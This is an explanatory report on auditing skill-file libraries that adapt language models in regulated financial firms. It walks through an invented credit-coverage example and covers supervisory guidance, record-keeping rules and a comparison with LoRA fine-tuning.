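# Auditing and overseeing skill libraries that adapt language models in regulated financial firms

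## What a skill library is and how it changes a deployed model's answers

A skill library is a set of written procedures that a firm adds to a language model's prompt at run time so that the model handles a kind of work as the firm requires. Each procedure is kept in a skill file, a text document that explains when and how to carry out a task and sometimes includes program code. The technique suits banks and other regulated firms because many of them reach a commercial model through a vendor's interface and cannot alter the model itself, but they can write skill files, keep every version and have a credit officer read them. These firms must also be able to account for the results, so they need to test whether the model follows the instructions in its skill files as well as read them.

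### Weights, prompt and context

A language model contains billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training and determine its output. The base model is the model as the vendor supplies it, before the firm adapts it. The prompt consists of the standing instructions, the question and any documents that go into the model with a request. The context is everything the model has to work from at a given moment, including the prompt, what the model has written so far and what its tools have returned. The context has a limited size, measured in tokens, which are pieces of text about as long as a short word.

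A model produces its answer one token at a time. It uses its weights *W* and the current context *c* to compute a probability for every possible next token, P(next token | *c*, *W*). The software around it picks a token, appends it to *c* and repeats the calculation. A skill file adapts the model by adding text to *c*, whereas fine-tuning, the older method, changes *W* through further training. For example, if the context contains a sentence defining interest coverage as EBIT divided by interest expense, "EBIT" becomes a more probable continuation when the model writes out the ratio. If the next request omits the file, the probabilities return to what they were, because *W* has not changed. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (Dong, Gao et al., 2026) likewise defines a skill as procedural knowledge that augments a model when it runs, without changing its parameters.

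The same formula shows the limits of the method. Added text makes some continuations more likely, but the model does not execute it the way a conventional rule engine executes a rule. Other text in the context or a strong tendency from training can outweigh it. The effect also depends on *W*, so the same file can work differently with a different base model.

### A credit assessment with two coverage ratios

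In an invented example, a bank uses a language model to draft corporate credit assessments. One borrower reports earnings before interest and taxes (EBIT) of 9.0m and interest expense of 4.0m for the year. It also reports EBITDA of 12.0m, which adds back 3.0m of depreciation and amortisation, the yearly charges that spread the cost of long-lived assets over their useful lives. Interest coverage is earnings divided by interest expense, and it measures how comfortably a company can pay its lenders. The bank's credit policy requires coverage of at least 2.5, calculated using EBIT.

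The correct ratio is 9.0 / 4.0 = 2.25, so the borrower fails. A draft that uses EBITDA gives 12.0 / 4.0 = 3.0, so the borrower appears to pass.

This mistake is easy to make because reputable sources use both definitions. *Interest Coverage Ratios*, a Federal Reserve staff note (McCoy, Palomino and colleagues, 2020), defines the ratio with EBIT. According to the Boston Fed's *Interest Expenses, Coverage Ratio, and Firm Distress*, the typical definition uses EBITDA, and the ratio is common in covenants, the conditions in a loan contract that restrict a borrower or set thresholds for its finances. For example, a covenant might require coverage of at least 4 at the end of every quarter. A credit file can therefore contain a loan agreement that uses one definition and a bank policy that uses the other. Both definitions appear in the training data of a model trained on a great deal of financial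 text, but nothing in that training identifies which one is this bank's rule. *ASDA* (Yim, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on generating skill files from a model's recorded errors, lists an incorrect ratio definition among the recurring errors in credit assessment.

### What a skill file contains

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced the most common skill format in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (October 2025). It published the format as an open standard that December, and OpenAI's *Skills* documentation describes a compatible system, so a firm can keep one set of files for models from either vendor.

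Agent Skills' *Specification* defines a skill as a directory containing a file named SKILL.md. The file opens with a short header that must include a name of at most 64 characters and a description, of at most 1,024 characters, of what the skill does and when to use it. The procedure follows as ordinary text in any layout, though the specification recommends step-by-step instructions, examples of inputs and outputs, and common edge cases. Optional folders hold scripts, reference documents and templates. The required header fields do not include an owner, an approver or a version number, so a bank that wants those in the file has to add them in an optional metadata field.

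For the invented bank, a small library might look like this:

```
credit-assessment/
├── SKILL.md                    name, description, index
├── ratios/
│   └── wrong-definition.md     coverage and leverage ratios
├── covenants/
│   └── missed-constraints.md   tests in the loan agreement
├── scripts/
│   └── coverage.py             calculates the policy ratio
└── references/
    └── credit-policy.md        the policy text itself
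```

The arrangement follows Yim and colleagues, who give each combination of topic and error type its own file and use the top-level SKILL.md as an index that maps topics and typical failures to file paths. Within a file, each entry, or pattern, deals with a single recurring mistake. It describes the gap in knowledge, states the conditions for use, lists the steps and adds a worked example or a code template. The pattern for the coverage error could be as short as this:

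```
Pattern: EBITDA used where bank policy requires EBIT
When to use: the task asks for interest coverage under
  the bank's credit policy.
Steps:
  1. Take EBIT for the year from the income statement.
  2. Divide it by interest expense for the same year.
  3. Compare the result with the policy minimum of 2.5.
Do not substitute EBITDA.
```

A credit officer with no training in machine learning can check every line of that against the policy manual, but scripts need a reviewer who can read code. Anthropic's *Agent Skills* documentation explains that the model can run a script without loading its code, so only the output enters the context. A stored copy of the context would show that coverage.py returned 2.25, but not how it calculated that figure.

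### One request from start to finish

When an analyst asks for the coverage section of the assessment and attaches the borrower's accounts, the request passes through two components before it reaches the model. The harness is the software that manages the model's context, tools and sequence of steps. The selector, often a language model itself, picks which skill files go into each prompt.

1. The request arrives, and the harness passes its text to the selector.
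2. The selector compares the request with the index in SKILL.md. It does not read every file in full. In the system that Yim and colleagues built, it can choose more than one file, since a single question may need several kinds of guidance. Here it picks ratios/wrong-definition.md.
3. The harness copies that file into the prompt, next to the bank's standing instructions, the accounts and the question.
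4. The model writes its draft. With the pattern in its context it is more likely to divide 9.0 by 4.0, report 2.25 and mark the policy test as failed.
5. The harness runs a check on the draft, and an analyst reads it before anyone relies on it.

The check in the last step can be ordinary code, which gives the same result every time and does not rely on the model following instructions. *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* (Bako, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill at Airbnb that drafts guidance for customer-support staff and backs it with quotations from internal articles. A script compares each quotation with the article it cites and rejects the output if the words do not match. In 110 of 132 real cases, a language model acting as judge found the quotations sufficient to reconstruct the right procedure. In the other 22, the quotations were genuine but not sufficient.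 Code of this kind guarantees only the property it tests. A script at the bank could confirm that 9.0 divided by 4.0 is 2.25, but the draft would still be wrong if the model had taken the 9.0 from last year's accounts.

### Files put into the prompt and files the agent must open

The steps above describe injection, in which the skill text is in the prompt before the model begins its answer. Most products instead use what Anthropic calls progressive disclosure. At the start, the model receives only the name and description of each skill, about 100 tokens apiece. If it judges a skill relevant, it opens SKILL.md, which adds the full procedure to its context, ideally in under 5,000 tokens. It opens reference files or runs scripts only if the procedure calls for them. A model that works through a task this way, choosing its own actions and using tools, is called an agent. Progressive disclosure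 uses far fewer tokens when a firm has dozens of skills and a request needs only one. However, the procedure reaches the context only if the model opens the file, and the developers' guide from Agent Skills notes that most implementations leave that decision to the model's own judgment.

Injection tends to fail when the selector matches the request to the wrong topic or loads too much text. Yim and colleagues examined a sample of cases that their model answered correctly without skills and incorrectly with them. Most often, the model had followed guidance that the question did not need and abandoned a correct answer. They attribute this to their selector, which loaded all the files for a topic together. The same could happen at the invented bank with a question about a covenant that the loan agreement defines on EBITDA. If the selector loads the coverage pattern along with the covenant file,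 the pattern's last line could lead the model to use EBIT, which is the wrong figure for that question.

With progressive disclosure, the characteristic failure is that the model never opens the relevant skill. *SKILL-USE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Eight models were given 177 tasks, each with a relevant skill that the model could see only by name, description and file path unless it opened the file. Every model ran in two harnesses, Claude Code and Codex. GPT-5.5 opened the relevant skill in about 97% of runs in either harness, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened it in 32% of runs in Claude Code and 65% in Codex. Yet in the Claude Code runs where DeepSeek-V4-Pro did open the file, it met 59% of the prescribed requirements, weighted by importance, against 62.5% for GPT-5.5. The two models therefore differed much more in whether they opened a skill than in how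 well they followed it. The tasks came mostly from software and office work, so the percentages do not carry over to credit analysis, but opening a skill and following it are very probably separate problems there too.

Other evidence on unopened files is thinner but agrees. Jones (2026), in *Skills Over MCP*, reports early experiments by a working group on distributing skills together with software tools. Models often used the tools without first reading the available skills, and sometimes failed before they found the instructions. Explicitly telling them to read the skill first helped, but less as the context grew longer.

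Skill text can disappear from the model's context during a long session, because many harnesses shorten or summarise older parts of the context when it fills up. The Agent Skills guide warns that the model then continues without the instructions and without any visible error, and it advises developers to exempt skill text from pruning. A bank largely avoids the problem if it handles each assessment as a new request and injects the files each time.

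Injection is safer for a rule that applies to every borrower, such as the 2.5 minimum, because the bank can confirm from the prompt alone that the rule was included. Progressive disclosure suits open-ended work where nobody knows beforehand which procedures will matter. OpenAI's documentation describes an option between the two, in which the prompt includes an instruction to use a named skill.

### What the firm controls and what the vendor controls

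| Part | Usual controller | What the firm can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the base model | Vendor | Outputs only |
| The firm's own skill files and index | Firm | Full text, every version |
| Ready-made skills from the vendor | Vendor | Depends on the product |
| Selector | Firm if it builds one; otherwise the base model does the selecting | Its choices, if the firm logs them |
| Harness | Firm or vendor, depending on the product | Full code or documentation only |
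| Checks on the output | Firm | Full code |

In OpenAI's hosted service, a request can name a fixed version of a skill or ask for the latest one. If a bank asks for the latest version, the model's instructions change whenever the bank uploads a new version or, for a skill that OpenAI maintains, whenever OpenAI updates it. Confidentiality also depends on how the skill is set up. Anthropic keeps skill definitions and execution data under its standard retention policy, even for customers with a zero-retention agreement for other data, so a bank that uploads its credit policy as a skill should expect Anthropic to store a copy. OpenAI lets a firm keep the files and run the scripts on its own machines, but any text that enters the prompt is still sent to OpenAI's model.

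The vendor also determines how much authority skill text has. In OpenAI's system for hosted and local skills, skill text ranks with the user's other input, below the system prompt, where a developer places standing instructions. If an analyst asks for coverage "on the usual EBITDA basis", that remark and the skill's approved pattern have equal rank. A bank that wants its policy to take priority has to put the rule in the system prompt as well, or catch the conflict in the output check.

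Banks already have terms for controlling systems they cannot fully inspect. Model risk management is a firm's practice of developing, validating, monitoring and governing models whose errors could cause loss. Validation is the assessment of whether a model performs as expected for its use, and of its limits. It is unrelated to the skill format's "validate" command, which checks only that a skill's header is well formed. Effective challenge is critical analysis by objective experts who have the knowledge, independence and standing in the organisation to get a model changed. These definitions follow the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The guidance excludes generative AI, but it addresses a problem that also arises in the credit case: a bank has to validate a vendor's product even when the vendor withholds the code, data or methodology behind it. For the coverage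 test, the bank has to validate the base model, skill files, selector and harness together, because a change in any one of them can turn a 2.25 back into a 3.0.

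## What supervisors expect a financial firm to be able to show

Before the invented bank uses its credit-assessment library on a real borrower, it needs to know what evidence an examiner could ask for. Bank supervisors write about models, vendors and records rather than skill files, so the bank has to work out part of the answer itself. It can draw on statutes and regulations, which are binding, and on supervisory guidance, which is not binding but shows how examiners are likely to think. Almost every conclusion about skill files is an inference from these sources, and the bank should label it as one in its own papers because an examiner may read the same texts differently.

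### The federal guidance and its exclusion of generative AI

On 17 April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance through Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

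SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software that doesn't rely on such theories. A statistical scorecard that estimates a borrower's probability of default is therefore a model, but the bank's script coverage.py is not.

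Footnote 3 excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because both are new and changing fast. It adds that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its controls over any tool the guidance does not cover. The language model that drafts the credit assessment is therefore outside SR 26-2, but the bank still has to choose controls for it and be able to explain the choice.

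Even for a conventional model, failure to follow the guidance does not by itself lead to supervisory criticism. But the agencies may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. The law firm Davis Polk calls this a backstop. The power to act comes from banking law, not the guidance, so a bank that lent for a year on wrong coverage ratios would probably struggle to defend itself by citing footnote 3, though this is an inference.

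The exclusion depends on the technology rather than the task. Suppose the draft assessment also quotes a default probability from the bank's scorecard. SR 26-2 still covers the scorecard, although it does not cover the language model that writes about it. If a skill file instructs the language model to use the scorecard on a class of borrower it was not developed for, the bank has extended a conventional model beyond its purpose, and the guidance recommends fresh analysis of the new use and its limitations. A change to a skill file can therefore call for new analysis under SR 26-2 even though the file itself is out of scope.

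The guidance's account of validation is also a sensible starting point for the language model. One part of validation, called conceptual soundness, assesses the design, including its assumptions and qualitative judgements. A credit officer can do much of this for the skill files by reading them, but the bank cannot inspect the base model's design. Where reviewing the theory is impractical, the guidance accepts other evidence, such as benchmarking against other models.

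Another part, outcomes analysis, compares a model's output with what happened in the real world, which reviewers cannot do just by reading a skill file. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies say that when a design relies heavily on expert judgement, quantitative outcomes analysis helps to evaluate that judgement. This applies closely to skill files, which consist almost entirely of expert judgement. To test the skill library, the bank has to measure whether the draft applied the credit policy correctly, which an officer can check in a few minutes. Defaults take years to observe and mostly test the policy itself. If a borrower's coverage is 2.25, a coverage figure of 3.0 is still wrong even if the borrower repays in full.

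Validation normally comes before first use. If an urgent business need prevents that, the guidance suggests that the bank inform the relevant people of the model's limitations and restrict its use or monitor it more closely.

In Bulletin 2026-13 the agencies also promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI "in the near future". Such a request invites comment and often precedes new guidance. The consultancy Protiviti (2026) still described it as forthcoming in June 2026, and it is unclear whether the agencies have issued it since.

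### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), and a supervisory framework for its examiners. The OCC uses "super intelligence" for everything that federal law already calls artificial intelligence, along with the technology's promise and advancing capabilities. The term therefore includes a bank's drafting assistant, not just machines beyond human ability. It follows an executive order from earlier that autumn. The OCC explains in a footnote that the principles in Bulletin 2026-13 apply to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so the new framework is more relevant to generative and agentic AI, which the April guidance left out.

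The framework is guidance for examiners and creates no expectations for banks. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). But a bank would be unwise to ignore it. Schroeder (2026) noted in a Reuters report, *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, that banks typically comply closely with such documents although they are not binding. The framework is most useful to banks for anticipating examiners' questions.

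The OCC's supervisory framework for bank use of super intelligence has sixteen components, grouped into six pillars: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. The details below come from Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), and their application to skill files is inference.

A bank may document a system's purpose by stating what the system is and is not designed to do. The record may also cover who can invoke the system, which data it can reach, what actions it can take and when a person must review or suspend it. The header of a skill file covers only a small part of this. An examiner would also want to see which uses of the library are prohibited, such as consumer loans.

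The risk pillar concerns the consequences if an output or action is not fit for purpose. Relevant factors include the financial effect on the bank and its customers, how easily the bank can reverse a decision, and how much the system can do unaided. The OCC also gives an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. The tier may depend on the potential consequences, how much agency the system is given and how closely humans oversee it, rather than on technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting.

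For the invented bank, the same files can therefore belong in different tiers depending on how they are used. While an analyst reads every draft and a credit committee decides, either could catch a wrong ratio. If the bank later lets a failed coverage test freeze a borrower's credit line automatically, errors will have more serious consequences and there will be less oversight, even though the library has not changed. A bank that classifies files rather than their uses would miss this.

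The control pillar includes human review, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity and model risk management. Human-in-the-loop control means a person reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it. Human-on-the-loop control means a person monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. Neither helps much if the reviewer only checks that the output looks plausible, because a coverage ratio of 3.0 looks ordinary even if it is wrong. The reviewer has to recalculate the ratio or see the result of a check that recalculated it.

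On model risk management, the framework nearly restores what the April guidance excluded. Under the framework, certain principles of model risk management may be instructive for developing, using, validating, governing and monitoring these systems. The scope, frequency and independence of the work may vary with the potential consequences, the rate of change, the system's non-determinism (it can answer the same question differently on different runs) and its reliance on vendors' continuously updated models. A skill library on a commercial model changes quickly, is highly non-deterministic and relies heavily on the vendor. One successful run of the coverage case is therefore weak evidence that the system is reliable, and a validation from last spring may no longer apply to the current system.

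For oversight, the bank may name accountable executives and owners for each use, keep a complete inventory and require approval at meaningful points in the system's life. It may monitor rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance. Monitoring rare events matters for a library because a pattern can improve average performance while causing errors in a small class of cases, such as covenants that really do use EBITDA.

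Resilience is the ability to detect a failure, contain it and continue critical work. The assurance pillar calls for evidence that the controls keep working. It covers testing, documentation and auditability, vendor risk, and internal audit and independent challenge. The rigour and independence of testing may depend on how material the use is. The OCC describes its considerations as illustrative, so a bank has to set and defend its own threshold for an acceptable error rate.

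### State examiners and the questions already in use

A bank with a state charter has both a state and a federal supervisor, and state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). On 16 September 2026 the state agencies' umbrella body, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. These tools do not create new law. They also cover state-licensed financial firms that are not banks, according to the announcement carried by Targeted News Service, so a lender without a bank charter may face similar questions. The tools include generative systems that the federal model-risk guidance leaves out, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026).

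US regulators have been asking banks how they use advanced AI models, what limits they place on them and how they monitor them, Schroeder reports. These questions began before a framework was in place. Investment firms seem poorly prepared for similar questions from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Few have clear policies on human oversight of AI or on how vendors should handle cybersecurity, according to *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* (Shaw, 2026).

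The OCC and the FDIC have also adopted standards that direct examiners towards material financial risks and away from concerns about process and documentation, as Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* describes. For a skill library, a missing approval date will probably matter less to examiners, while a bad pattern will matter as much as before. A bank that has put its effort into tidy files and little into test cases is therefore poorly prepared for the criticism it is more likely to face.

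### Reasons for refusing credit and periods for keeping records

Some legal duties apply whatever technology a firm uses. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that turns down an applicant to give specific principal reasons. Citing internal policies or saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must also accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered.

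Business borrowers have weaker versions of these rights. A consumer normally receives notice within 30 days of completing an application. A bank must notify a company with revenue above $1 million within a reasonable time, and must provide written reasons if the company asks for them in writing within 60 days. This rule would apply to the invented borrower.

The word "actually" is hard to satisfy with a language model, because the model can produce a fluent reason for any refusal, even if that reason had no influence on the result. The coverage pattern shows which factor the bank meant to use, and a stored prompt shows that the pattern was in the context, but neither proves that the model relied on it. The bank can avoid most of this difficulty if code calculates the ratio, a credit officer decides on the basis of that ratio, and the letter gives the officer's reason. The rule does not require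 this design, which is inferred from it, but the bank could then document the calculation and the officer's decision instead of having to explain the model's internal workings, which it cannot do.

Regulation B also requires a lender to keep the records of a consumer application for 25 months after notifying the applicant of its decision, and those of a smaller business's application for 12 months. For a larger company, the period is 60 days, or 12 months if the company asks for the reasons for the decision or for the records to be kept. The rule covers the information the lender used to evaluate the application. If skill files shaped that evaluation, it would be prudent to keep the exact versions for at least as long.

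SEC Rule 17a-4 requires broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, to keep communications relating to their business for three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. They must keep certain core financial records for six years. The communications include messages that a language model drafted and the firm sent to customers. Firms must also keep every revision of their compliance, supervisory and procedures manuals until three years after they stop using it. A skill file that sets out how the firm complies with a trading rule looks very much like part of such a manual. If it is, a developer who overwrites last month's version destroys a record the firm was legally required to keep.

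### Britain, the European Union, Canada and Singapore

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) defines models more broadly than the US agencies do. Its supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, is guidance for banks permitted to use internal models to calculate regulatory capital. The statement's definition of a model allows for qualitative inputs and outputs, so it can cover a system that writes a credit opinion. The PRA also asks banks to consider applying the relevant controls to important rule-based methods that are not models. A British bank therefore has a reason to bring both the language model and coverage.py under its model risk framework, while SR 26-2 covers neither.

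The EU's AI Act classes as high-risk any AI system intended to evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except systems for detecting financial fraud. This category doesn't cover the corporate assessment in the example, but it would cover a version of the library for personal loans. The duties for high-risk systems include technical documentation, automatic logging and human oversight. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years, and logs must normally be kept for at least six months.

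Under the Act, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. A bank that writes skill files to make a general model score consumers may well do this, even if it never changes the weights. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest, so a lender should check the Act's current consolidated text for its deadline.

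Canada has gone the opposite way from the United States. Its banking supervisor's Guideline E-23 takes effect on 1 May 2027, applies to all federally regulated financial institutions and includes AI methods in its definition of a model. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore opened a consultation on proposed guidelines for AI risk management, which cover generative AI and agents. Firms would have to keep an inventory of their AI uses and assess how material each one is. A bank that works in several of these countries would gain little from separate, lighter controls for its American skill library.

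### The dispute over the American exclusion

Critics say the agencies left the hardest questions to banks. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that bankers now have to settle many concerns about AI themselves, especially about agents. It cites a finding that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies leave large gaps in cover. That figure is weak evidence about what model-risk guidance would have prevented, because it starts from a year when hardly anyone used these systems and does not isolate banks. A better argument is that without a common standard, each bank sets its own, and a bank in a hurry has an incentive to set it low.

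Some officials share the worry. State attorneys general want Congress to go in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, as Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has attacked the higher bar for supervisory criticism and warned that it could obstruct oversight of risks that AI makes worse, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The two policies together give the critics a stronger case than either does alone, because firms have no stated standard beforehand and are less likely to get a warning afterwards.

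Defenders of the change start from the defects of the old guidance. The law firm Davis Polk reports that it was widely seen as too prescriptive yet unclear in key areas, and expects future guidance to include principles for AI. Sullivan & Cromwell describes the replacement as more flexible. In *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, Stanley (2026) notes that regulators consider definitive guidance impractical while the technology changes so quickly, but insists that banks must still confront the risks. Campbell reports in *Bowman* (2026) that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favours lighter supervision of low-risk uses. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) argues that examiners' existing tools can help ensure that these systems operate safely.

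Skill libraries give some support to the case for the exclusion. A bank may correct a pattern several times in a month, and if every correction needed the full validation that suits a capital model, staff would leave known mistakes in place while they waited. But this argument is much stronger for drafting aids than for systems that affect who gets credit. For credit systems, a bank needs to know how much evidence is enough, and the exclusion does not settle this. The OCC's framework reduces the uncertainty, but it applies only to the OCC's own examiners and sets no binding standard.

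The bank also risks more by testing too little than by testing too much. Testing more than an examiner would have asked for takes some extra staff time, but with less testing the bank may learn about a wrong pattern only after a year of bad decisions. For any use that influences lending, it is safer to apply the principles of SR 26-2 voluntarily and adjust them to a system that changes often.

### Part of the model, a setting or a procedure

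The bank has to classify a skill library before entering it in its inventory. SR 26-2 does not settle how to classify one, so any classification is an inference, and each of the obvious options has consequences.

Treating a skill file as a procedure is the easiest option, because it reads like a page from the credit manual, the credit policy department can own it, and an approval route already exists. Approving the text settles what the bank wants the model to do, but not how often the model will do it. A manual assumes readers who follow it and ask when something seems odd, but models in tests by Han and colleagues missed many of a skill's requirements even after opening the file.

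Rewording a prohibition in the file has unpredictable effects, unlike raising a spending limit from 500 to 600. Ordinary software change control may therefore not be enough, though an IT department might prefer to use it and call the file a setting. Calling it a setting would not necessarily free the bank from model risk management either, since SR 26-2 lists parameter values, alongside data and complete models, among the vendor products that can make validation difficult.

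A skill file is in effect part of the model, so the bank has to validate the two together. But if the bank treats every file as a model, or every edit as a new model, its model inventory fills with entries that mean little and small repairs become slow.

The most workable arrangement is to inventory each use of the system rather than each skill file. The entry for "drafting corporate credit assessments" would list the base model, the skill library, the selector, the harness and the output checks, with the version of each. The library is then a controlled component of that system. Its text is also a procedure, so the credit policy department approves what each pattern requires, while the validation team judges whether the whole system meets those requirements. For a broker-dealer, the retention rule for manuals may therefore apply to the text. Scripts such as coverage.py can follow normal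 software controls.

This also suits a bank that rents its model, because a skill library is a customisation of the vendor's product. *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*, a summary of the April guidance, lists documentation of customisations among the controls for vendor models. The summary calls such documentation a requirement, which is too strong for non-binding guidance, but the advice is sound.

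The inventory should show which patterns each use depends on and which uses depend on each pattern. If six uses share wrong-definition.md, one mistake in it can damage six kinds of output, and an owner who wants to change the file for one use needs to know about the other five. SR 26-2 treats common assumptions, data and methods as a source of aggregate risk, and a shared pattern is a common assumption.

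Change control can then depend on what the edit could affect. Suppose the credit committee raises the minimum coverage ratio from 2.5 to 2.75. A borrower with EBIT of 10.4m and interest expense of 4.0m has coverage of 2.6, which met the old minimum but falls short of the new one. The bank has to change the policy text in credit-policy.md, the third step of the coverage pattern, and any script or output check that contains the old figure. If it misses one, the model receives two minimums and may apply either. The committee's decision authorises the new minimum, but only a test on borrowers with coverage between 2.5 and 2.75 shows that the system now uses it.

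Rewording a step or prohibition requires the pattern owner's approval and a run of the affected test cases, but not a committee decision. A new description in the index can change which files the selector picks, so the tests should include requests that ought not to trigger the file. Even a spelling correction should have its own version number and a short automatic test, because the bank cannot tell by reading whether the model will treat the two texts alike. When the base model changes, the bank must revalidate the whole use, including files that nobody has edited.

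### Questions for the firm and where the answers belong

The table applies these texts to a skill library. The second column separates law from guidance. The items in the third column are all inferences, since other records could meet the same need.

| Question for the firm | Basis | Item that answers it | What reading and testing can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose: what may the system do, and what is off limits? | Guidance: OCC, purpose pillar | Inventory entry for the use, with excluded tasks; description in each SKILL.md | Reading shows the intended limits; testing shows whether the system respects them |
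| Owner: who answers for the use, and who for each rule? | Guidance: OCC, oversight pillar; Federal Reserve, by analogy | Named executive in the inventory; owner and approver in each file's metadata | Reading is enough |
| Version: what was in use on a given date? | Guidance on inventories; law where a retention rule covers the record | Fixed version numbers for the base model, files, selector, harness and checks; an archive of old files | Reading is enough if the archive is complete |
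| Change: what changed, why, and who approved it? | Guidance: Morrison Foerster on reassessment after material changes | Version history with the reason, the approval and the test results | Reading shows the edit; testing shows its effect |
| Test: does the library help, and what does it break? | Guidance: OCC, assurance pillar; Federal Reserve, by analogy | Dated results for the same cases with and without the skills | Only testing can answer this |
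| Reason: why did this applicant not get credit? | Law: Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Pattern that states the criterion, result of the calculation, officer's decision, and the stored record linking them | Reading shows the criterion and the recorded decision; neither reveals what the model relied on internally |
| Vendor: what does the firm depend on but not control? | Guidance: Federal Reserve on vendor products, by analogy; OCC on third parties | List of vendor components, record of customisations, and the firm's own test results | Reading covers the contract and documentation; testing covers behaviour |
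| Retention: how long must the evidence last? | Law: Regulation B, SEC Rule 17a-4 or the EU AI Act, where they apply | Retention period for each file version and each decision record | Reading is enough |

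## Choosing between a skill library and fine-tuned weights

The invented bank could prevent the coverage error by writing the EBIT pattern or by training a model on past credit assessments that use the right ratio. Either method would make the model more likely to answer 2.25 than 3.0, but a validator would have very different things to examine in each case.

### How fine-tuning changes a model

Fine-tuning starts from example requests paired with the answers the bank wants. For each pair, the training software calculates the probability the model assigns to the wanted answer, then adjusts the weights slightly to raise it. In *FinVector-Market-4B*, Khaybullina (2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights this way on 17,489 financial examples. The run took 32 minutes on one graphics processor.

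That run used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For one layer of the model, *Parametric Skills* (2026) gives the formula *W′* = *W* + *BA*, where *W* is the original grid of numbers and *B* and *A* are two much thinner grids. If *W* measures 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At a rank of 16, *B* is 4,096 by 16 and *A* is 16 by 4,096, so the adapter adds 131,072 numbers to that layer, less than 1% of the count in *W*. The firm can attach, detach or swap the adapter without changing *W*.

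The adapter is small, but nobody can read it as a list of rules. When the layer receives internal values *x*, the adapter adds *BAx* to the layer's output, so the same numbers in *A* and *B* are used to answer every request. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) notes that this addition depends on the input and can spread through the model's whole internal state, however low the rank. Training also fits all the numbers to all the examples at once, so no row of *A* or *B* holds the rule about EBIT. *From LoRA to Language* (Swadha, Shekar and colleagues, 2026) compared adapters for 20 skills and found them mostly alike, with an average similarity of 0.88 on a scale where 1 means the same direction.

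### What a validator can do with each

| Task | Skill library | Fine-tuned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Read it | A credit officer can read every pattern | The weights are only numbers, though the training examples are readable if the bank kept them |
| Compare two versions | A text comparison shows each changed word, but only a test shows the effect | A comparison shows that the numbers moved, and only tests show what that means |
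| Trace a rule to policy | Each pattern can cite a clause of the policy | The bank can link policy to training examples, but not to particular weights |
| Remove one rule | Delete the pattern, then test for the old behaviour | Retrain without the relevant examples, or detach the whole adapter |
| Test it | Run the same cases with and without the files | Run the same cases with and without the adapter |
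| Freeze it | Store and fingerprint the files; a vendor may still change the base model | Store and fingerprint the adapter and the base model, if the bank holds both |
| Move it to another model | The text loads anywhere, but its benefit needs a new test | The adapter fits only its own base model, so the bank has to retrain |

For example, when the minimum coverage ratio rises from 2.5 to 2.75, a bank using skills edits the figure wherever it occurs and reruns the tests. With fine-tuning, the training data contains old assessments that passed borrowers at 2.6, which was correct under the old minimum. The bank has to find those assessments, relabel or drop them, retrain the model and check that its other behavior hasn't changed. The bank could instead put the new minimum in the prompt, but the prompt would then effectively be a skill file, and it would conflict with what the adapter learned.

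Testing is the one task where the two methods are level.

### The case for skills

Proponents of skill libraries assume a firm that rents its model. Yim and colleagues say that fine-tuning locks expertise to one model and that this expertise goes out of date with each release. A skill library needs no access to the weights. They argue that credit officers can correct the text, compliance staff can certify it against policy, and engineers can rebuild it after an upgrade without revalidating "opaque fine-tuned weights". They call the result fully auditable, "an assurance that fine-tuning cannot offer".

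Their experiments do not test that last claim, because they compared skills with other ways of improving prompts, not with a fine-tuned model. The argument about access is sound for a bank that cannot obtain the weights. The argument about expert correction also holds, provided the experts understand that they are correcting an instruction that the model may not follow.

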